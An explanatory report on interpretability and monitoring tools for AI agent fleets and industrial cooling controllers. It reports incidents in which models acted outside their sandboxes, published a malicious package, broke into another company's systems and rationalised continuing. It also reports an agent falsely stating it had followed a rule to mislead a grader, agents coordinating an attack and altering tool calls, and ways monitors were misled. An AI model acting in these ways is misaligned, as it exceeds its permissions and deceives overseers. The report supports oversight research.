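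Engineers need labelled examples to find useful weights. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe that recognises conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write examples of high- and low-stakes requests. In early batches, particular words revealed the label, so they changed how GPT-4o wrote the examples and removed those still dominated by such words. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out the borderline cases that a real monitor has to judge.

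The engineers then run the language model on each example and save the activation vectors from one layer. For an example with score p, the error is −ln p if the label is "high stakes" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "low stakes". A score of 0.62 gives an error of 0.48 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. A program adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average error over all the examples, leaving the language model unchanged.

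A probe can score every token, and a run may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the operator has to combine the scores into one. The operator can use the average, the highest score, or the highest average over any short stretch of text. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

Finally, the operator chooses a threshold above which the probe raises a flag, based on examples that were not used to fit the probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose theirs by weighting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary users.

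A probe monitoring the imagined fleet needs a very strict threshold. If it scores all 2 million daily calls and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones, it raises about 200 false flags a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe would raise about 20,000 false flags a day and would be usable only as the first filter in a two-stage review.

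The operator also needs enough harmless examples to know that the rate really is that low. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. To be 95% confident that no more than a share α of future harmless cases will score higher, it needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − α)

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies this rule to probes. A 5% rate requires 59 examples, while a 0.01% rate requires about 30,000. Calls in the same run resemble one another, so 30,000 calls from 150 runs would not be enough. Taking one call from each of 30,000 runs would use three days of the fleet's work, and someone would have to establish that those calls were harmless.

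### Accuracy and cost in tests

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical notes and records of models using tools. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The probe used roughly a millionth as much compute as the monitors it matched, because the model had already computed the activations during its ordinary work.

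McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method is accurate enough to block users on its own, and recommend probes as a first filter. That seems right for agents too. A further difficulty is that an agent can do high-stakes work without misconduct, for example by carefully renewing a hospital's certificates. A probe of this kind could help an operator decide which runs to examine more closely, but it couldn't detect whether anything had gone wrong.

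Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a narrower target. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked for requests to help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones, made by adding large amounts of computer code to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also had another model disguise attacks as stories:

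| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

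The simple linear probe did acceptably on short attacks but missed almost every long one, because it averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose the score, w·h + b, is 5 for each harmful token and −3 for each harmless one. In a prompt with 200 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones, the average is 2.3, well above zero. If the same 200 harmful tokens are in a prompt of a million tokens, the average is −2.998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

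Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but any harmless token can then cause a false flag. One probe that used this method caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging scores over windows of ten tokens is a compromise that smooths out a single stray token but still lets a short attack stand out. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive. Agent runs have the same problem, because the revealing step may take up only a few hundred tokens in a transcript of several million.

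The windowed probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combination in which Gemini 2.5 Flash checked only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed similar probes in Gemini. Those probes check users' requests, however, and this experiment doesn't show how well a probe would assess an agent's actions over many steps.

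The disguised attacks reveal a different weakness of probes, which learn whatever separates their training examples. This may be a topic, a tone or a common phrase instead of the property the operator cares about. On an unfamiliar task, that feature may be missing from a bad run or present in a harmless one. Activations also shift with the subject, so a threshold that worked for web server tasks may be wrong for payroll tasks. However, McKenzie and colleagues significantly improved their probe by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would use it.

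Changing the model is a bigger problem, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes finding compromised agents by comparing their activations with a stored pattern of normal work, and it keeps a separate pattern for each underlying model. An operator that replaces its model should therefore expect to retrain its probes and set new thresholds before relying on them.

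### Tests on agents

Gao tested probes on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In each case the agent read a tool result containing hidden instructions from an attacker. The probe then used the activations at the agent's next request to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. Gao ran each case ten times.

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. One of Gao's probes achieved 0.922, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

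A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC averages over every pair of harmless and bad runs, while an alarm's usefulness depends on the few harmless runs that score highest. Suppose six of 100 harmless runs score above every bad run and the other 94 score below every bad run. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows only five false alarms catches no bad runs, because the six highest-scoring runs are all harmless.

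This was a small test. Gao had set a minimum of 40 bad cases beforehand and got 38, so the paper labels the evidence insufficient. Counting a false alarm in any of ten attempts also gives a higher false-alarm rate than single runs would. In a separate test on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. The rule above requires 29 even for a 10% rate, so no threshold was set. Results were better in two tests without agents acting over many steps, where monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at their 5% thresholds. Gao concludes only that a good ranking doesn't establish a working alarm, not that probes fail. Operators should ask anyone offering a probe for its recall at a stated false-positive rate, measured on whole runs.

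Gao's agents made no predictions over hours or days of work, but Anthropic has some evidence from longer runs. After the hacking incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic calculated how the probe classifiers that guard its released models would have scored the models' actions. Each incident run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript Anthropic tested.

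That recall is high, but the classifiers detect hacking in general. They also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the models were attacking their assigned targets. The classifiers flag so much that Anthropic doesn't use them in its cybersecurity evaluations. The result suggests that a probe can keep recognising a subject throughout a long run, but it doesn't show that a probe can recognise when a run leaves its scope.

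When Anthropic ran part of its later-review system on the Mythos 5 incident, the text monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A probe may be harder to mislead than a text monitor, but it can still be misled, because it reads activations that the model computes while processing the same misleading text.

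### Tools for investigating a run

A probe needs a question in advance, and after an incident the investigators often don't have one. **Sparse features** give them a list of candidates. Researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, where nearly all the a's are zero

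Each direction d is a feature, and researchers usually work out its meaning by reading the texts in which it is most active.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so a user who couldn't see the tool's output would have assumed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers estimated that a feature for numbers ending in 91, which the model had computed before it called the tool, contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's result.

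A dictionary can describe only the concepts it contains. In an audit exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it. Sparse features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim that connected them.

**Steering** tests whether the model uses the information that a feature or probe has found. Researchers change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes:

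h → h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with a concept, and α sets the strength of the change. Repeating the test with a random direction shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused.

In one such test, Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed the activations at a single token, in the direction that turned "reward" into "penalty", and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with random changes. This is good evidence that information about the reward influenced its choice. Steering is imprecise, though. When the researchers tried to change the word a model planned to use in a rhyme, they succeeded only about half the time, and some verses were garbled.

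**Readouts in words** are the easiest to use and the easiest to overinterpret. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives an activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original vector h and the rebuilt vector ĥ:

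error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the second model can rebuild most of the vector, the description must contain much of the same information. The versions the researchers tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between vectors.

Anthropic used this tool on Claude Mythos Preview during training. The model had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts for repeated commands, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and described the added line as a way to mislead that grader. Nobody could have learned this from the transcript, which contained no explanation, although comparing the added line with the rest of the script would have exposed the false statement.

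The descriptions also contain false claims, and training doesn't make these noticeably rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some claims against the model's input text and found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about what the model believes can't be checked this way.

Researchers can change the situation and see whether the readout changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, sampling 50 random tokens from each transcript. They found such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The share of transcripts with such signs was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the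 prompts more realistic tended to lower the share. But in one evaluation the tool found fewer signs than were present in the model's own writing, because the sample mostly missed the relevant passage. The tool is therefore better for comparing situations than for measuring how strongly a model suspects something.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produce single words instead of descriptions. They measure how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

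J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in h)

The Jacobian lens multiplies h by J, a table with one number for every pair of activations, and then applies the step the model normally uses to choose its next word. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it outputs them.

In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations behind those two words, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it had not before. A model can therefore behave well in a test partly because it has recognised the test, which is worrying for an operator.

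The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can still write fluently and do much of its routine processing when the representations that the lens reads are suppressed, though it struggles with complex reasoning. The lens therefore cannot show much of what a model computes. The words it does show are ambiguous without a sentence around them. For example, "trick" might refer to the model's plan, the user's request or a trap that the model has noticed in a file.

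### Internal evidence in Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has used several of these methods to investigate whether Claude Mythos 5 knew it was on the real internet when it published its malicious package. In July the company largely accepted the model's written statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on those statements.

The model could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of the results as likely to have come from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

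The internal evidence weakly suggests that the model had unstated doubts about whether the environment was simulated. The template lens measures how closely an activation vector resembles the average vector that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. The natural language autoencoder gave a similar result. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real.

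That second figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool indicates "real" when a model is in a simulation. Since these descriptions often contain false claims, some of the 44 could be errors. The agreement between two different tools is stronger evidence, but both effects are modest, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcripts with questions and examined the activations behind the answers. In 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated, descriptions of the activations repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions could simply be accurate summaries of the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

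For the internal research model, which broke into another company's application, Anthropic did compare answers where the model carried on with answers where it stopped. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed the rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but it doesn't say how many such answers it examined. If it examined only the remaining 15 from this question, a signal that appears in 10 of 210 answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

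Reruns with edited transcripts gave firmer evidence because they measured what the model did. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated route.

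So acknowledging a possible risk to real systems was not enough to stop Mythos 5, whatever it believed during the incident. Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less sure how to interpret reruns and internal readouts. That is a reasonable general rule, but it fits this incident poorly because the main dispute was whether the written reasoning was sincere.

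Anthropic still can't say whether Mythos 5 knew that its argument was wrong. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Claude Opus 4.7 was an easier case because it had written openly that its target was real. The open question was whether it thought it had permission. In reruns, a banner stating that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

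### From a signal to a conclusion

Suppose a probe meant to detect the destruction of evidence raises a flag while the certificate agent is working. The flag suggests that the agent's activations contain information related to destroying evidence. The agent may be about to delete a log, but it may instead be reading a rule against deleting logs, or may have noticed that an earlier run deleted one.

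Steering can help test whether the information affected the agent's action. If weakening the pattern makes the agent leave alone a log it would otherwise have deleted, then the information did affect the action. But the agent may still have thought the deletion was routine housekeeping. To establish an intention, an investigator has to know what the agent was trying to achieve and how it understood its situation, and nobody has an independent measurement of either to check a readout against.

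The timing of a signal can rule out some explanations for it. In the test with the rigged tool, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was registering the mismatch, not carrying out a plan to deceive.

Probes also have a theoretical limit. A model's activations depend only on its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text it has processed. As Gao points out, this means they can't contain information about a run that a perfect reader with unlimited time couldn't work out from the complete text. A probe gives easy access to information that is hard to extract from the text, which is valuable in a fleet with 10,000 runs a day.

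An operator should use internal signals to decide which runs to examine first and which explanations to test. Stopping a run is easier to justify by its actions, scope and effects than by internal signals. If a probe flags nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, since the probe may never have been trained or tested on that kind of task.

### Access to the activations

Only whoever runs a model's weights can read its activations, so a customer that rents a closed model depends on the developer to run probes and share the results. The customer could instead have an open model read the agent's transcript and probe that model, but this would show only how the second model represents the text. Like any other text monitor, it would miss whatever the transcript leaves out.

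An operator that runs an open model can read the model's internal states itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and ready-made autoencoders for several popular open models. The operator still needs serving software that exposes the activations, labelled examples from its own tasks, and someone who can tell a useful readout from an invented one.

The operator shouldn't try to store every activation. If an activation vector has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, a single layer takes up 16 kB per token. For the imagined fleet's 2.5 billion tokens a day, that comes to 40 TB a day, more than 500 times as much as its logs. Saving only the probe's score, calculated during the run, takes almost no space. If the operator also keeps the full transcript and the exact model version, it can run the text through the model again after an incident and recover nearly the same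 activations.

### Inspecting a numerical controller

With a numerical controller, an investigator can often read the goal directly, because engineers wrote it down as a formula. Suppose a cooling controller chooses the temperature target with the lowest total cost:

cost = predicted energy use in kWh + 5 × predicted minutes above the safe temperature

The controller's log might contain these forecasts for the next hour:

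| Target | Predicted energy | Predicted minutes above the limit | Cost at 5 per minute | Cost at 10 per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 °C | 500 kWh | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 22 °C | 440 kWh | 0 | 440 | 440 |
| 24 °C | 400 kWh | 6 | 430 | 460 |

The controller chooses 24 °C and accepts six minutes of overheating because the engineers set the penalty too low, not because anything malfunctioned. With any penalty above about 6.7, it would have chosen 22 °C. An operator who logs only the chosen target would see the unsafe setting but not its cause, so the log should also include the forecasts for the rejected options.

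The formula shows only what the engineers asked for. If it omits humidity or wear on the compressors, even a controller that works well will ignore them. Some controllers are neural networks that learned from past rewards and output a target without scoring each option. The operator then has the reward formula used in training, but no guarantee that the network learned to follow it in every situation.

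Input sensitivities help with both kinds of controller. The operator changes one sensor reading slightly, holds the rest constant and recalculates the target:

sensitivity = change in target ÷ change in reading

If the outdoor temperature rises by 1 °C and the target falls by 0.2 °C, the sensitivity is −0.2, which looks reasonable. If a 1 °C rise in one indoor sensor's reading lowers the target by 1.5 °C, the controller depends heavily on that sensor, and a fault that makes it read 2 °C too high could lower the target by about 3 °C. A strong response to something irrelevant, such as a sensor in an empty room, suggests that the controller has learned a coincidence from its training data.

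Measuring a controller's sensitivity to each input is the counterpart of steering. It is far more dependable, because each input has a known meaning and the operator can repeat the calculation offline without touching the plant. But the result holds only near the conditions in which the operator measured it. A controller that behaves sensibly on a mild day may respond quite differently in a heatwave or when two sensors fail together, so the operator should repeat the test across the full range of conditions and with combinations of faults.

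These inspections show why the controller chose a setting, given its forecasts. To learn whether the forecasts were right, the operator must compare them with each site's meter readings.

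## Finding patterns across many agents and sites

Comparing a controller's forecasts with one site's meter will reveal a large error there, but probably not a small error that occurs at all 20 sites, because at each site the small error looks like ordinary variation. Similarly, if every run in the imagined fleet retries a failed download 20 times, no reviewer will object to any single run, but the package service will receive 200,000 extra requests a day. On 4 July, the combined traffic of OpenAI's agents took down such a service.

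Coordination between agents is also hard to see in a single run. When one agent leaves a file on a shared service and another acts on it, both may have permission for every step, and neither transcript shows the whole exchange. The operator has to compare the two transcripts to see it.

### Joining records from different runs

Trace identifiers connect the steps of one task, but they don't connect runs that began as separate tasks. To link those, the operator looks for something that their records have in common:

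| Shared item | What a match can reveal | Common harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | One run has copied another's token | A service account that many programs use |
| File | One run has left notes or tools for another | A standard software library |
| Service | Runs from unrelated tasks meet in one place | Every run needs that service |
| Destination | Many runs send data to the same outside address | A server that provides updates |
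| Time | Runs change their behaviour together | A scheduled restart |

Most matches between runs are meaningless. If all 10,000 daily runs read the same configuration file, linking every pair creates nearly 50 million links. It is better to draw an arrow from the run that wrote a file to each run that later read it. One file then creates at most 9,999 arrows, and none if the operator's deployment software wrote it.

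Here are five invented log entries:

| Time | Run | Site | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | 4821 | 3 | Writes file F to the package service |
| 02:31 | 7710 | 11 | Reads file F |
| 02:33 | 7710 | 11 | Connects to a new outside address |
| 02:40 | 9034 | 17 | Reads file F |
| 02:41 | 9034 | 17 | Connects to the same address |

The graph has two arrows, from run 4821 to each of the others. A monitor reading run 7710 alone would see a download followed by a connection, which is common when installing software. The joined records suggest that file F determined where both runs connected. An investigator can read one file and three transcripts instead of 10,000 transcripts. File F may still be an ordinary package that checks for updates.

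New links between agents deserve attention first. The operator can keep a list of which kinds of agent normally read each other's files and flag a link between two kinds that had never exchanged anything before, such as certificate and payroll agents.

The operator should next look for bursts of activity. If agents independently create an average of four shared files an hour, 15 or more in an hour should happen about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Real agents often start in batches, so the operator should set the threshold from past data instead of this calculation. Any sensible threshold would have flagged the main message board in July, when agents posted more than a thousand messages in its first three hours.

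To find destinations that many runs share, the operator can count how many separate runs contact each outside address and compare the count with the previous month's. An address that 40 runs at 12 sites contact for the first time on the same night is worth investigating, even if each run sent it very little data.

Sometimes looking at the shared service itself is enough to spot a problem. Besides the marked entries, the copy of OpenAI's message board held about 18.8 million others from the same location. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a random sample that over 90% of these were related to cheating on hacking tasks and under 5% looked like ordinary use. Anyone who opened 20 random entries would very probably have seen that something was wrong.

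An arrow shows that one run could have influenced another, but the second run may not have used what it read. The graph also leaves out any channel that the operator doesn't record. For example, some of the July agents exchanged files through outside services, and OpenAI's records would have shown these exchanges only as connections to the same destinations.

### How investigators reconstructed the July attack

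Wijk and colleagues did this kind of analysis after the event, using the copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They began with fixed text patterns, which sorted the board's 1.2 million marked entries into file fragments, questions, results and other types. To recognise a file, their software grouped entries with similar names, put them in order and tried to decode the combined text. It fully recovered 4,489 files. The patterns also found about 38,000 entries containing shared information or ideas and 19,000 requests. About 82,000 entries remained unclassified, and most of these seemed to be stray file fragments.

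The messages made little sense alone, so the investigators also had to find out who wrote and read them. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript in sections and picked out the most important messages that the agent had written or acted on. Matching the messages written with those acted on produced a list of writers and readers, and a smaller model sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. The list held about 110,000 messages, more than the board did, partly because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The smaller model separated two broad kinds of work so poorly that the investigators merged them.

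Even so, the links revealed an organisation that no single transcript could show. One agent sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed its assignments on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that traced back to that agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but either figure would make that agent the first to investigate.

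On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned the others to stop an experiment because those taking part had gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. In no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours did more than four agents stop. The timing suggested that the experiment might have been the cause, but the investigators didn't confirm this.

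To put events in order, they used moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and predicting each from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also over-represents stretches with many known times. The reconstructed sequence is therefore reliable for events hours apart, but much less so for deciding which of two agents discovered something first.

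**Checking for missing data** changed the investigation most. Without it, Wijk and colleagues might have described a minority of the attack as the whole. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, in which the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

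### What the AI analysts got wrong

In twelve sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for particular behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or deleting messages, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the sweeps.

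The sweeps returned false positives and missed real cases. One sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to alert anyone. An early sweep for deception missed the altered tool calls. The investigators found some of them in follow-up analysis, and only then added a sweep that searched directly for tampering.

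The written reports had subtler faults. One analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When the investigators asked for a second opinion on the misleadingly labelled code change, another analysis agent suggested the change was less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

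Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Their counts deserve more trust than their anecdotes because they could test a count by sampling or by hiding known answers. Summaries of why an agent acted can't be tested this way, so someone has to check them against the transcript.

### Aggregate analysis that protects privacy

Wijk and colleagues had permission to read everything, but an operator whose agents handle customers' data may want to know what the agents are doing as a group without letting analysts read individual runs.

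In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for this purpose. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model names and describes each group, and Clio discards groups drawn from too few people. Analysts see each group's size and description, such as "debugging web applications". Anthropic has said that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

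Clio was built for conversations. A summary of an agent's run needs to focus less on what the user asked for and more on which services the agent used, what blocked it and what it tried next. In the imagined fleet, a group of 300 runs at 14 sites might be described as "looked for another route after a blocked download". A reviewer might dismiss any one of those runs, but if the group has tripled in size since last week, that suggests a fault in the environment or a change in the model.

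The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events. If the system shows only groups of at least 50 runs, the three runs that used file F will never appear. Aggregate analysis therefore helps find widespread habits, but the operator still needs the graph and the individual monitors to find small conspiracies. The summaries can also repeat an agent's misleading account of its work, so building them from recorded actions as well as text is safer.

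### From Google's data centres to other buildings

The operator of a numerical controller already has comparable numbers from every site. In the best-known example, DeepMind and Google built a system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres and left staff to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which applied the settings itself.

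Every five minutes, that system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded any actions it was unsure about. It checked the best remaining action against limits that the data centre's operators had set. The local control system then checked the action against its own limits before changing any equipment. Staff could take back control at any time, and the ordinary rules would resume.

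Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% at the launch nine months earlier. They measured the savings against the data centres' performance before the AI took control. This comparison is weak because newer equipment, better maintenance or different weather could also have changed the energy used for each unit of cooling.

The trials with Trane Technologies, published in 2022, had a stronger design. Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane alternated daily between the AI and the existing controller for three months at each of two facilities. They discarded the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

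An invented example shows why the matching matters:

| | Existing controller | AI controller | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy in a mild hour | 400 kWh | 360 kWh | 10% |
| Energy in a hot hour | 800 kWh | 760 kWh | 5% |
| Average if the AI has 75% hot hours and the other has 25% | 500 kWh | 660 kWh | −32% |

The AI saves energy in both kinds of weather but looks much worse in the raw average, because it did most of its work in the heat.

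In the trials, the system used 50 sensor measurements and 12 possible settings. For each option it considered, it predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures and flow rates. The building's own control system could alter a requested setting before it reached the equipment. A controller's log therefore needs both the requested and the applied setting, or an investigator may blame the AI for a change the building's software made.

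The existing controller had used many of the same settings all the time, so a model trained on its records could predict energy use accurately while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing between them. Mankowitz and colleagues detected this with sensitivity tests. For example, they raised a water temperature setting by 0.5 °F and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected.

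The meters could also be wrong. When only one chiller was running, the reading at its outlet should have matched the reading in the shared pipe, but over time the two readings drifted apart. When somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensor, its readings jumped. An operator comparing sites could easily mistake such a jump for a change in the controller's behaviour.

The savings of 9% and 13% are smaller than the earlier 30%, but they are better evidence. Engineers had tuned the existing controllers beforehand, which made them harder to beat. But staff fixed software during the trials, so the results don't describe one unchanging system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. It also questions whether public sources establish that Google's data-centre system used reinforcement learning, in which a program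 learns from rewards. Mankowitz and colleagues, however, say their algorithm is similar to Google's.

Other companies have since applied the approach to many sites. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system from the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research organisation. The system manages cooling across TELUS's network sites, where cooling uses about 40% of the energy.

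### What cybersecurity agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on such systems. It comes from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. The advice is voluntary and covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and factories.

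The agencies recommend that an operator list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and log all their inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. The operator should also set safe limits for each device and decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before a non-AI system takes over. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

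CISA is most cautious about AI that directly changes how equipment runs, because problems can grow before anyone notices. It advises operators to limit such control unless a person is involved in the decision. A controller that acts every five minutes can't wait for a person each time, so operators need to set thresholds at which it must stop for a person's approval. CISA also warns that false alarms distract staff, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. Every fallback in this section depends on staff keeping that skill.

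Comparing sites requires sending data out of each plant, and the agencies point out that a central store of operating data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack. They prefer designs in which the plant sends out only the measurements or summaries that others need and gives outsiders no permanent access. This works well for comparing sites, because each site can send a daily figure, such as the difference between predicted and actual energy use, to a monitor that has no connection back to the equipment.

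### A small shift at 20 sites

Suppose each of the operator's 20 sites sends that figure every day. At a typical site, it varies around zero with a standard deviation (the usual size of random variation) of 400 kWh. The operator installs a new version of the controller, and energy use rises by 200 kWh a day, or half a standard deviation, at every site.

At one site, this is unremarkable. If the figures follow the usual bell curve, a difference at least that large in either direction occurs on about 62% of ordinary days. Averaging over many sites makes the random variation partly cancel out, while the shift remains. For n independent figures with standard deviation σ, the average varies with a standard error of

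standard error = σ ÷ √n

With 20 sites, the standard error is 400 ÷ √20, or about 89 kWh. The average shift of 200 kWh is therefore 2.2 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance on about one day in 40. Seven independent days give 140 figures, which reduces the standard error to 34 kWh and puts the shift 5.9 standard errors from zero, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. A single site would need 140 days to provide the same evidence, and by then the fleet would have wasted 560,000 kWh.

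These calculations assume that the operator knows each site's normal average exactly. If the operator instead estimates the average from the 28 days before the change, the 5.9 figure falls to 5.3.

The operator also has to allow for how many measures it checks. If it tracks 50 independent measures and raises an alarm whenever one is 2.2 or more standard errors from zero, it can expect a false alarm nearly every day. With a threshold of four standard errors, it can expect one about every ten months.

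### When the sites are not independent

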